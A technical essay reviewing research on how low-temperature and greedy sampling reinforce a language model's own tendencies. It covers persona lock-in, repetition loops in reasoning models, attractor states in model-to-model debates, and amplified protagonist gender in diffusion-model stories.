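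So some models can distinguish their own text from other text, at least implicitly. But they predict the next token more confidently after their own text, and discounting that text as evidence about the speaker would not explain the added confidence.

### Could a model notice the sampler?

Text sampled at a low temperature contains too many probable tokens, and a model might detect the excess and stop treating the words as ordinary evidence. The excess is certainly measurable. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, recovers the temperature of a finished text by solving

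Σᵢ uᵢ(observed) = Σᵢ E[uᵢ | T]

for T. The left side adds up the logits of the tokens that appear in the text, and the right side is the total that sampling at temperature T would give on average. With texts of 200 tokens, the estimate was usually close when the same model had generated the text. It broke down at very low temperatures, where different settings produce identical text, and at high ones. Human writing came out near 1, from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news, so text sampled at T = 0.5 should stand out.

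This is a calculation that someone performs on a model's outputs, and it doesn't show that any network does the same internally. Even an ideal reader would need some time. In Example 1, once persona A dominates, sampling at T = 0.5 raises the share of x from 80% to 94%. Each token then gives, on average,

0.94 ln(0.94 / 0.80) + 0.06 ln(0.06 / 0.20) ≈ 0.08 nats

of evidence for sharpening, so reaching odds of 20:1 takes about 37 tokens. The speaker belief reaches 99% in about five. Real text could reveal the sampler sooner, because many tokens depend on the temperature without distinguishing the personas.

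The feedback wouldn't necessarily weaken if the reader noticed the sharpening, either. The reader might conclude that A or B wrote the text with exaggerated habits. If A writes x 94% of the time and B 6%, each x multiplies the odds of A by 16 instead of 4, and lock-in happens faster. The words stop being evidence about the persona only if the reader concludes that a program drew them from the model's own mixture of A and B, so that no persona chose them.

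Models have done poorly when asked to judge their own temperature. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) followed up the report on Gemini's attempt to infer its own setting by testing two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2 (*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*). Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a "factual" one. In a second test, their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

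A single sentence contains little information about temperature, so a longer text might have given better results. A model could also adjust its predictions without being able to report why. G. and Lindsey found a similar separation in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The model could often say when someone else had written the opening of its reply, but it relied on comparing the reply with what it had been about to say, and this mechanism was separate from the internal signals of surprise that affect its entropy. Low temperature favors words the model already expected, so it seems unlikely to trigger the comparison mechanism.

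The models also show no implicit signs of discounting. In G.'s authorship test, the Assistant claimed its own summaries at a rate of 0.85 to 0.88 at every temperature tried up to 1, and the rate collapsed only at 2.5 and above. G. and Lindsey tested this more directly by tracking entropy while the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continued web text. Entropy stayed roughly flat at T = 1, fell as the text went on at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature.

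They explain this with a rule fitted to single tokens:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before a token, S is that token's surprise, and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards. The constant a is positive, so an unsurprising token makes the next prediction more confident. With unbiased sampling, S equals H on average, so the first term averages to zero. In the hill example, H is 1.13 nats but the average surprise at T = 0.5 is only 0.91, so the rule predicts that entropy will fall. For the base model, β is close to zero. At the start of a chat reply, β is strongly negative, so a post-trained model becomes more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

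This is feedback from the sampler to the model's predictions, and the model amplifies the sharpening instead of compensating for it. It is less clear whether the feedback involves the speaker. In Example 1, entropy settles at 0.50 nats at any temperature because A and B are equally predictable. A lasting difference in entropy between temperatures could mean that more predictable speakers are becoming dominant, but repetition would also lower the entropy.

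### What the other person's turns do

A user's messages can reverse the sampler's effect. Suppose that in Example 1 the text contains four more x's than y's, which puts the odds of A at 384:1. If the user then adds a message that counts as five y's, the odds fall to 0.375:1, and the sampler starts to reinforce B.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far such shifts go in practice. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while each played up to 275 roles. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from that of the default Assistant to get a direction. A reply's position along this direction indicates how Assistant-like the model is. In conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the user, all three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing but drifted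 well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on that message and less on its previous position. If so, the sampler would have little ability to fix a character across turns, since every message resets much of the evidence. In coding conversations, the user's messages keep returning the model to the Assistant.

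However, the regression included only the users' messages, so it can't show how much the model's own replies add. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of the two are hard to separate. A user who receives a slightly mystical answer is likely to ask a more mystical question, and the sampler's earlier choices then influence the model through the user's words.

### When models talk only to each other

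Without a human in the conversation, all the text after the opening comes from samplers. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, many of them between two copies of the same model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Debates by different models started close together and moved apart, and each model tended to finish in its own region. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places, and the pattern also appeared when the two copies had no sides to defend.

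The headline measure makes the regions look more distinct than they are. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and report that the result exceeds one for every model. But that distance already includes the spread, so the score can't be less than one. A second score in their appendix leaves out the spread and is below one for four of the eight models. For those four, the nearest rival's endpoints lie closer to the model's centre than the model's own endpoints do.

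The debates did not generally narrow either. By the last turn, replies varied less from topic to topic than at the start for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but more for the other five models. Copies without assigned sides settled at different levels of support for the topics and did not keep moving to extremes. Such loops can still lead to exaggeration. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's tendencies.

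When different models were paired, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku about a quarter, so other speakers' turns matter here too, though they affect some models less than others.

The main comparisons vary the model, the partner, the topic, the roles and the seed, but not the temperature, so they can't separate the sampler's effect from the model's own preferences. We would expect similar endpoints across seeds if one persona already had most of the probability in the speaker belief, even with unbiased sampling. If sharpening were entrenching whichever of several personas happened to become most probable early on, repeated runs of the same debate should sometimes end differently.

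## Repetition loops at low temperature

The most familiar failure of low-temperature sampling is repetition, in which a model writes the same sentence over and over until the software stops it. In these loops, the text already sampled influences later predictions, and researchers have measured this feedback far more thoroughly than anything involving personas. Loops are therefore useful evidence for the feedback argument, although they are not the same thing as persona lock-in.

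### The same words or the same speaker

A repetition loop repeats the same words, whereas persona lock-in keeps the same speaker, usually with new words. In a loop, the entropy of the next token falls towards zero because only one continuation remains likely. It stays higher after lock-in. In Example 1, it settles at 0.50 nats once one persona dominates, and at T = 0.5 the less likely token is still sampled 6% of the time.

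A repetition loop and a settled persona can each occur without the other. Suppose a text starts looping while the model assigns 60% probability to one persona and 40% to another. If both personas would continue the loop with probability close to one, the repeated tokens provide almost no evidence about which is speaking, and Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at about 60% and 40%. Conversely, the model can assign all the probability to a novelist persona and write a hundred pages without repeating a sentence.

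The wording can also change while the persona stays the same. A repetition penalty, often used to suppress loops, lowers the probability of tokens that are already in the text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty turned the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", which is still a refusal.

A loop is evidence of persona lock-in only if the speaker's other habits have settled too. One could check this by deleting the repeated passage or changing the subject and seeing whether the same voice continues across runs. Lock-in also makes loops more likely when the dominant persona is very predictable, because fewer likely words lead out of a repeated sentence.

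### How a sentence reinforces itself

Holtzman and colleagues used the term degeneration for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three repeats of a phrase.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages |
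|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| T = 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus, P = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Human writers | 0.28% |
| Unbiased (T = 1) | 0.22% |

The model was the same in every row except the human one, so the differences come from the sampler. The last row also provides an estimate of the probability GPT-2 gives to repetitive passages, about one in 450. Greedy decoding produced them three times out of four. Sharpening favours loops for the same reason it favours the writer of form letters, which is that each token is easy to predict. Loops therefore don't show that sharpening favours the most probable kind of text.

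Holtzman and colleagues also saw the probability of a phrase rise each time it was repeated. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this in detail. They pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times in a row and recorded how probable its tokens were at each repeat, using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. For a sentence of L tokens, the average probability in repeat n is

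TPₙ = (1/L) · Σₗ P(token l of repeat n | all the text before it)

and TP₀ is the average when the sentence first appears. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens were already more probable than they had been the first time. TPₙ then kept rising with n until it levelled off.

Sentences from books and Wikipedia, which had a high TP₀, rose in probability faster and further than strings of random words. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each repeat triples the odds of a token. A token that starts at 30% becomes the most likely one after one repeat and passes 90% after three. A token that starts at 1% needs five repeats to become the most likely and seven to pass 90%. Text sampled at a low temperature consists of tokens that were probable to begin with, so it reinforces itself soonest.

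On this account, improbable sentences should eventually catch up with probable ones as they are repeated, and in larger models they do. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, tested models of up to 65 billion parameters and found that even random strings had a probability close to one after ten repeats. They suggest that larger models and more training data explain the difference from the earlier result.

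In both experiments, researchers inserted the repeats by hand. When a model generates its own text, the sampling settings affect whether those repeats occur. Suppose a 20-token sentence has appeared once, and the model gives each token of a second copy a probability of 0.9, with one alternative at 0.1. Unbiased sampling (T = 1) completes the copy with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Sampling at T = 0.5 completes it 78% of the time, and greedy decoding always does. If further repeats raise the probability of each token to 0.99, unbiased sampling produces another four or five copies on average before leaving the loop, while sampling at T = 0.5 produces about 490.

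### Reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence occurred in it at least 20 times.

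| Model | Looping responses at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The criterion is strict in order to exclude harmless repetition. Counting any 10-token sequence that occurred ten times raised QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the solution kept using.

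Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default top-k and nucleus settings, so even their runs at T = 1 were biased.

Within each family, larger models looped less. The two OpenThinker3 models were trained on responses from QwQ-32B, yet the smaller one looped more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B. If it had learned QwQ-32B's distribution exactly, it would have looped equally often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of loops. These errors arise during training, and sampling at low temperature turns them into loops.

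Looping also varied with problem difficulty, measured by accuracy at T = 0.8. At T = 0, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest third of problems in each exam and 13% of responses to the easiest third. The Phi-4 models showed the opposite pattern. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would present it in plain text, which happened more often on problems they could solve.

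Loops still occur in current models. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in two of ten samples on a long task in Chinese.

### Easy steps and hard steps

Pipis and colleagues attribute many loops to some steps being harder to learn than others. Restating a fact is easy to predict, but the next step of a proof is hard, and a model that can't identify the correct step divides its probability among several candidates.

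Their Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. There are n equally common kinds of context, and each has its own correct step. In every context, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, the same one everywhere, with probability p. The student can't tell the contexts apart, so it must use one set of probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ … qₙ for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss

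−p ln q₀ − (1 − p) · (1/n) · Σᵢ ln qᵢ

subject to the probabilities summing to one. The minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The student learns the easy step perfectly but splits the rest n ways.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time. The student assigns each hard step a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than half the easy step's 0.3.

| Student's temperature | Easy step | Correct step |
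|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

If the easy step leads back to the same decision, greedy decoding never gets past it, whereas greedy decoding from the teacher would always make progress. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause this loop, because splitting a probability of 0.7 evenly among them gives each about 0.23, less than the easy step's 0.3.

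In one experiment, a small network received a map in which a start point led to a hub with five outgoing paths, only one of which reached the goal. At each point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The network could learn everything except which path to take from the hub. With greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. On maps with shorter paths, where the correct choice is easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

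Real reasoning shows signs of the same problem. On a question about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3 1.5B kept restating that each word is its two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at T = 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and in 34 of the teacher's. This is a single example, but both models were continuing the student's text, so the difference comes from the models.

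### The same error at every return

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the map task, the training walks followed one of the five paths at random and returned to the start whenever the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the hub. The trained network came close, but its small errors tended to favour the same paths each time it came back. Greedy decoding turns even a tiny preference into a fixed choice, so the network visited its most frequent path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of walks. At every positive temperature tested, about 99% of walks did.

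Some of the apparent self-reinforcement in these loops is a stable bias that the sampler exposes repeatedly, rather than feedback, in which choosing a path adds it to the context and makes the network more likely to choose it again. Pipis and colleagues found that the network's most probable path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and its second most probable path was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never picks the second most probable path, so that path's persistence can't come from the network having chosen it before.

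### Why a higher temperature is only a stopgap

Raising the temperature makes it easier for the model to leave a loop, but doesn't help it identify the correct step. In the example for Proposition 3.1, the correct step and each of the four wrong ones have the same probability, so they remain equally likely at every temperature.

Higher temperatures reduce loops, but the outputs are still longer than necessary. Pipis and colleagues also trained a network on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths, taking the correct one on half of all visits to the hub. A perfect learner needs two visits on average to pick the correct path, while one that gives it a probability of 0.14 needs about seven. At T = 1, the trained network's walks averaged 67.4 in length, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The network reached the goal within the set limit in 72% of cases, while a perfect learner almost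 always would. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even though the loops had mostly gone.

Raising the temperature can be enough to remedy loops when the learning errors are small. In the task with random paths, the network's walks at T = 1 were as long as its teacher's. Changing the training data so that the walks slightly favoured paths they hadn't yet visited also removed the loops, even with greedy decoding.

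### Circular reasoning

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that when a model began to loop, the entropy of the next token dropped sharply towards zero and the probability of the top token jumped. In ordinary reasoning, both kept fluctuating. The model's internal activity for the same word also became almost identical from one cycle to the next.

Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a response into 200 groups according to the internal activity they produced. For some time before the model began repeating itself word for word, its sentences kept falling into the same few groups, though each was phrased differently. Many of these sentences expressed doubt, with openings such as "Wait" and "Maybe". This phase is the part of a loop most like persona lock-in, because a recognisable manner persists while the wording changes. But the model was also returning to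 the same unsolved problem, and the groups may reflect that instead of a hesitant character.

One study tested 20 open models on 700 tasks designed to cause loops: 400 logic or planning puzzles and 300 calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits. It distinguished statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits.

The table gives the share of responses with numerical loops, then the share with statement loops.

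| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 31% / 61% | 17% / 45% | 15% / 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 30% / 45% | 19% / 37% | 13% / 2% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% / 8% | 24% / 6% | 18% / 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% / 8% | 26% / 4% | 18% / 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% / 33% | 28% / 13% | 39% / 9% |

Statement loops nearly vanished at T = 1 in most models, but numerical loops persisted, and in Phi-4-reasoning they became more common as the temperature rose. Duan and colleagues changed the top-k and nucleus settings along with the temperature from column to column, and they applied a mild repetition penalty throughout, so the last column is not unbiased sampling.

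Some of the numerical loops may also be correct answers. The criterion is a repeated run of more than 500 tokens of digits. In one published example, the task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would meet the criterion by answering correctly.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, contrary to Pipis and colleagues. In Duan and colleagues' data at T = 0.1, the total looping rate for the R1-Distill-Qwen models falls from 92% at 7B to 67% at 32B, while larger Qwen3 models loop slightly more than smaller ones. The effect of size probably depends on the task and on how developers trained the model family.

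### Paraphrases that alternate

A model can also return to earlier wording that is no longer in its prompt. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each prompt contained only the latest version. The versions soon alternated between two forms. In one example, a filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in one round, "acts as a protection" in the next, and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

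They measured the cycle by comparing each version Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where d is the share of characters that must change to turn one version into the other, so τ = 1 means an exact two-step cycle. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-72B also showed a particularly strong cycle. For comparison, an ordinary paraphrase differed from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a τ of 0.32.

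When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature for GPT-4o mini, the versions differed more from one another but still alternated. Raising it further made the output nonsensical before the cycle broke. Part of the sharpening also came from how they selected paraphrases. By default, they sampled ten per round at T = 0.6 and P = 0.9 and carried forward the most probable one. Carrying forward a random one instead weakened the cycle.

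The cycle arises because each form is a likely paraphrase of the other. It persisted when four different models alternated, which suggests that they tend toward similar wordings. The models had no earlier version to copy, so the feedback came through their own tendencies. The feedback affected wording, and the experiment provides no evidence that the models' estimate of who was writing changed.

### Copying, or a repetitive speaker

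Within a single text, copying is a simpler explanation for loops than any belief about a speaker. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, develop induction heads, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes as components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Yan and colleagues showed that repeating just two tokens can be enough to encourage copying. They kept two tokens fixed in a sentence, replaced all the others with random ones, and repeated the pattern up to 20 times. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second following the first rose from about 0 to 0.4. They also found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage of English Wikipedia, the more likely it is to appear again, so copying is partly a correct prediction about ordinary text.

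Pipis and colleagues provide the best evidence for the alternative explanation, that a model infers it is reading a repetitive kind of text. In the map task, the probability of jumping back to the start did not normally rise as a loop went on. But when they replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the hub forever, the probability rose towards 1 as the loop continued.

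An exact Bayesian reader would do the same. An ordinary walk makes the round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while an endless one always makes it, so each round trip multiplies the odds of an endless walk by about 4.8. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the reader would give the endless walk a probability of 71% after five round trips and 98% after seven.

Copying explains more of the evidence from real models, because these models reinforce even strings of random words and isolated pairs of tokens, which suggest no particular speaker. The experiment with endless walks shows that a network can also learn to recognise a repetitive source, and that very few examples are enough. The explanations overlap, since an induction head could be part of how a network infers the source. But if the subject changes, a model that is only copying should repeat only the old sentence, if anything, whereas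 one that has inferred a repetitive speaker should start repeating new sentences too. None of these experiments tested that, so rising confidence in a repeated sentence is weak evidence that the model has settled on a character.

### From loops to characters

The strongest evidence that loops depend on feedback comes from removing the repeated text. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that detects a loop and deletes the repeated passage from the memory the model uses to predict the next token. On tasks designed to cause loops, this reduced the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points. The model was the same and decoding was greedy throughout, so the repeated passage must have been sustaining most of the loops.

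A model can also get stuck in repeated text that it didn't write. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3 1.5B reached a contradiction, went in circles for a while and finally got stuck in a loop. Pipis and colleagues had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue the response with greedy decoding, either from the contradiction or from the point where the student got stuck. The teacher found the mistake in all five attempts from the contradiction, but got stuck in the student's loop in all five from the later point. At T = 0.7, 34 of 50 continuations from the later point made progress. The two points belong to different steps of the problem, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated text, but the results from the later point show that sampling temperature affects whether a model stays in a loop already in its context.

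These results support the feedback argument's claims that sampled words change later predictions and that sharpening makes the change harder to reverse. They don't show whether the same happens with the model's belief about who is speaking. A repeated sentence is an unusually strong signal because every token of the next copy is already in the context. A character's habits are spread over many different sentences, and induction heads can't copy a new sentence that isn't in the context yet.

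Loops also don't show which persona would dominate. The reasoning models wrote in much the same voice whether they looped or not, and none of these studies estimated the probability the model assigned to other speakers. Testing which persona dominates requires running the model many times at each temperature, from a prompt that leaves the speaker open, and counting how often each persona appears.

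## Measured effects on the variety of characters

Variety between runs differs from variety within a single run. A model can fill every story with surprising words and still give each one the same kindly narrator, or it can write a hundred repetitive monologues, each in a different voice. When sampling removes a character, it reduces the variety between runs, so measuring the loss takes many runs.

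Measures of word choice can barely change when a persona is lost. In Example 1, the wording contributes about 0.50 nats of entropy per token once the persona has settled, or 50 nats over a hundred tokens. The choice between two personas with probabilities of 60% and 40% adds only 0.67 nats to the whole text. If a sampler eliminated one persona and left the wording alone, the entropy of the texts would fall by little more than 1%. To detect the loss, someone has to identify the character in each text and count how often each one appears.

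### The amplification slope

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing characters, because a rise from 50% to 60% is modest and a rise from 90% to 100% eliminates every alternative. Log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), avoid this problem. With data from many prompts, one can fit the line

logit(s) = a + β · logit(b)

where b is the probability that the model itself gives a character and s is that character's share of the sampled texts. If the slope β is 1 and the intercept a is 0, every character appears as often as the model predicts. A slope above 1 means that whichever character is ahead gains. A nonzero intercept means that one particular character gains whether it is ahead or not.

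When a single token decides between two characters, temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a plot of the log-odds at temperature T against those at T = 1 has slope 1/T and intercept zero. At T = 0.5, a character with a 60% probability at T = 1 rises to 69%, and one with 80% rises to 94%. The slope is usually smaller when the evidence is spread over several tokens. In Example 1, persona A rises from 60% to 65.3% at T = 0.5 and to 73.9% at T = 0.25. These increases correspond to slopes of about 1.6 and 2.6, compared with 2 and 4 for a single token.

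The intercept captures the advantage of being predictable. For the writer of form letters, whose rival has N equally likely opening words, the log odds after sampling are

(1/T) · logit(b) + (1/T − 1) · ln N

The slope is still 1/T. With N = 10 and T = 0.5, the intercept is 2.3, so the letter writer rises from 40% to 82%.

Truncation doesn't produce a straight line, because a nucleus threshold leaves moderate splits unchanged and removes rarer characters entirely.

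### The gender of a story's protagonist

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, measured this slope for one simple feature, the protagonist's gender. They asked models for short stories and biographies about people in 60 occupations, using three prompts per occupation and 20 stories per prompt for each sampler. Another model labelled the protagonist's gender. People checked a balanced sample of 200 labels and found 98.5% correct.

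The two main models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step the sampler picks a candidate token for every blank, keeps some and discards the rest. The sampler therefore controls both which token fills each blank and when, which adds a bias that ordinary language models don't have.

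LLaDA's default sampler keeps the proposed tokens that the model gave the highest probability. Suppose the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% at some position. The sampler proposes each word in that proportion, but it discards "she" more often, and "he" may then be drawn instead. Che and colleagues call this peeking, because the decision to keep a position depends on the token drawn there. They estimate that it multiplies the odds of the more probable gender by about 2.3 in LLaDA. That alone would reduce "she" from 40% to 22% in this example.

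To separate the model's effect from the sampler's, the study estimated the model's own probability that the protagonist is a woman. It ran the network once on a completely blank story and compared the probabilities of female and male pronouns at the position where a pronoun was most likely. These estimates agreed closely with the results from 120 stories per prompt, sampled at T = 1 one token at a time without peeking. The rank correlation was 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

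At T = 0.5 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, the slopes were as follows.

| Sampler | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.17 | 3.48 |
| Peeking | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| Most confident positions first, no peeking | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| Random order, no peeking | 1.49 | 2.16 |
| Gender drawn first, then peeking | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The slope understates the effect of greedy decoding, because this method always produces the same story from a given prompt. The fitted slope would be infinite if the protagonist always had the gender that the model initially favoured, but it was 2.17, so the protagonist often had the other gender.

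In the paper's most striking case, LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a manager being female, but its default sampler produced a female manager in only 21% of stories. Amplifying the majority would have raised the share of women, so a slope above 1 can't explain the drop. The fitted line for this sampler, which has an intercept of −0.79, predicts about 60% women. The manager is therefore an outlier and mainly illustrates a separate shift towards men.

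That shift comes from the order in which the sampler fills the blanks. When it starts with the positions where the model is most confident, it writes context that favours a man before it reaches the first pronoun. Che and colleagues saved unfinished LLaDA stories just before the first gendered word, then completed them all in random order. For prompts where the model had given each gender between 40% and 60%, stories begun in order of confidence ended up with a male protagonist 69% of the time, compared with 49% for stories begun in random order. The words already in the text had changed the character without naming a gender, and the argument about personas depends on this kind of feedback.

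### Temperature and the slope

Che and colleagues also varied LLaDA's temperature with no truncation. The table compares the measured slopes with 1/T.

| Temperature | 1/T | Slope without peeking | Slope with peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.43 |

Without peeking, the slope at T = 1 should be 1. It was lower because the sampler filled two blanks at each step, each independently of the other. The slope at T = 0.5 was 1.9 times the slope at T = 1, close to the predicted factor of 2. At T = 0.3, it rose more slowly than 1/T.

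When the sampler filled one blank at a time without peeking, the slope was 1.01 at T = 1 and 1.80 at T = 0.5 with a nucleus of 0.9. This is the clearest measurement here of sharpening acting on a character. A slope of 1.80 raises a gender with 70% probability for a given prompt to 82%, and one with 90% to more than 98%. The text at T = 1 was poor, though. Most of LLaDA's stories without peeking contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, although the prompts were in English.

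With peeking, raising the temperature can't restore the model's own proportions. The sampler proposes more unlikely tokens at higher temperatures, but it still discards them.

For comparison, Che and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model. Women were the protagonists of 78.6% of its stories at T = 1, 79.3% at T = 0.7, 80.5% at T = 0.5 with a nucleus of 0.9, and 81.7% with greedy decoding. These differences are small, but the figures pool all the prompts, which can hide a large effect.

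If 82 of 100 prompts gave women a probability of 90% and the other 18 gave them 27%, the pooled share would be 78.7% at T = 1 and 82% with greedy decoding, much as in the experiment. Greedy decoding would then have replaced the minority gender in 13% of all stories. The numbers would fit equally well if women had 96% in 82 prompts and zero in the rest, but greedy decoding would then have changed only about 3% of stories. The pooled shares can't distinguish these cases, and the paper gives no slope for Qwen.

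### Drawing the character first

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to choose the gender before writing anything else. Their method, Fork-First Sampling, works in four steps:

1. Run the model once on the blank story and read off the probabilities of "she", "he" and "they".
2. Draw one of the three, either in those proportions or from a chosen target such as an even split between women and men.
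3. Write the corresponding pronoun at the position where the protagonist's first pronoun is most likely to be the subject of a sentence.
4. Let the usual sampler fill in the rest.

If the model expects less than half a gendered pronoun in the whole text, the method does nothing.

In effect, the method samples the character without bias and sharpens the sampling of the wording. The slope fell to 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream. When the target was an even gender split, at least 98% of stories kept the gender that the method had set. Judged fluency rose by 0.45 points for LLaDA and 0.30 for Dream on a five-point scale. The method also works with greedy decoding, where the pronoun draw is the only source of randomness.

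Stating the gender in the prompt controlled the proportions equally well, but it lowered fluency by up to half a point. It also led to remarks that the protagonist's gender was unusual in about 3% of the stories, compared with 0.3% by default.

The planted pronoun works because the first gendered word determined the protagonist's gender in at least 97% of stories. No single word makes a narrator cynical or gentle in the same way. A model that writes from left to right also can't place a pronoun in the middle of a sentence before writing the start of it, so the choice would have to go into the prompt or the opening words.

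### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers increasingly use language models as substitutes for people in surveys. They have a model answer the same question many times as, say, a German or a conservative, with each answer generated in a separate run. The spread of the answers measures variety between runs.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey and collected 500 answers per question for each of ten groups. They compared persona prompting, which means instructing the model to answer as a member of the group, with OpinionGPT, which adds a small set of weights to the model for each group. Those weights are trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions.

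Answers were scored from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), so the maximum variance is 0.25. Between T = 0.6 and T = 1, average variance rose from 0.068 to 0.078 with persona prompting and from 0.104 to 0.112 with OpinionGPT. At T = 1 the two methods differed by 0.034, more than three times the increase from raising the temperature with persona prompting. At least within this range, how the model represented the group affected variance much more than temperature did.

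Even this small increase should be interpreted cautiously, because half of the prompts listed the answers in reverse order, which shifted the average answer by about 0.2. Mixing two sets of answers whose averages differ by 0.2 adds 0.01 to the variance, as much as the full change in temperature added under persona prompting. Some of the measured variety therefore reflects a preference for certain positions in the list rather than the group's opinions. Williams and colleagues also report that, at higher temperatures, fewer questions received only one answer and more replies were invalid.

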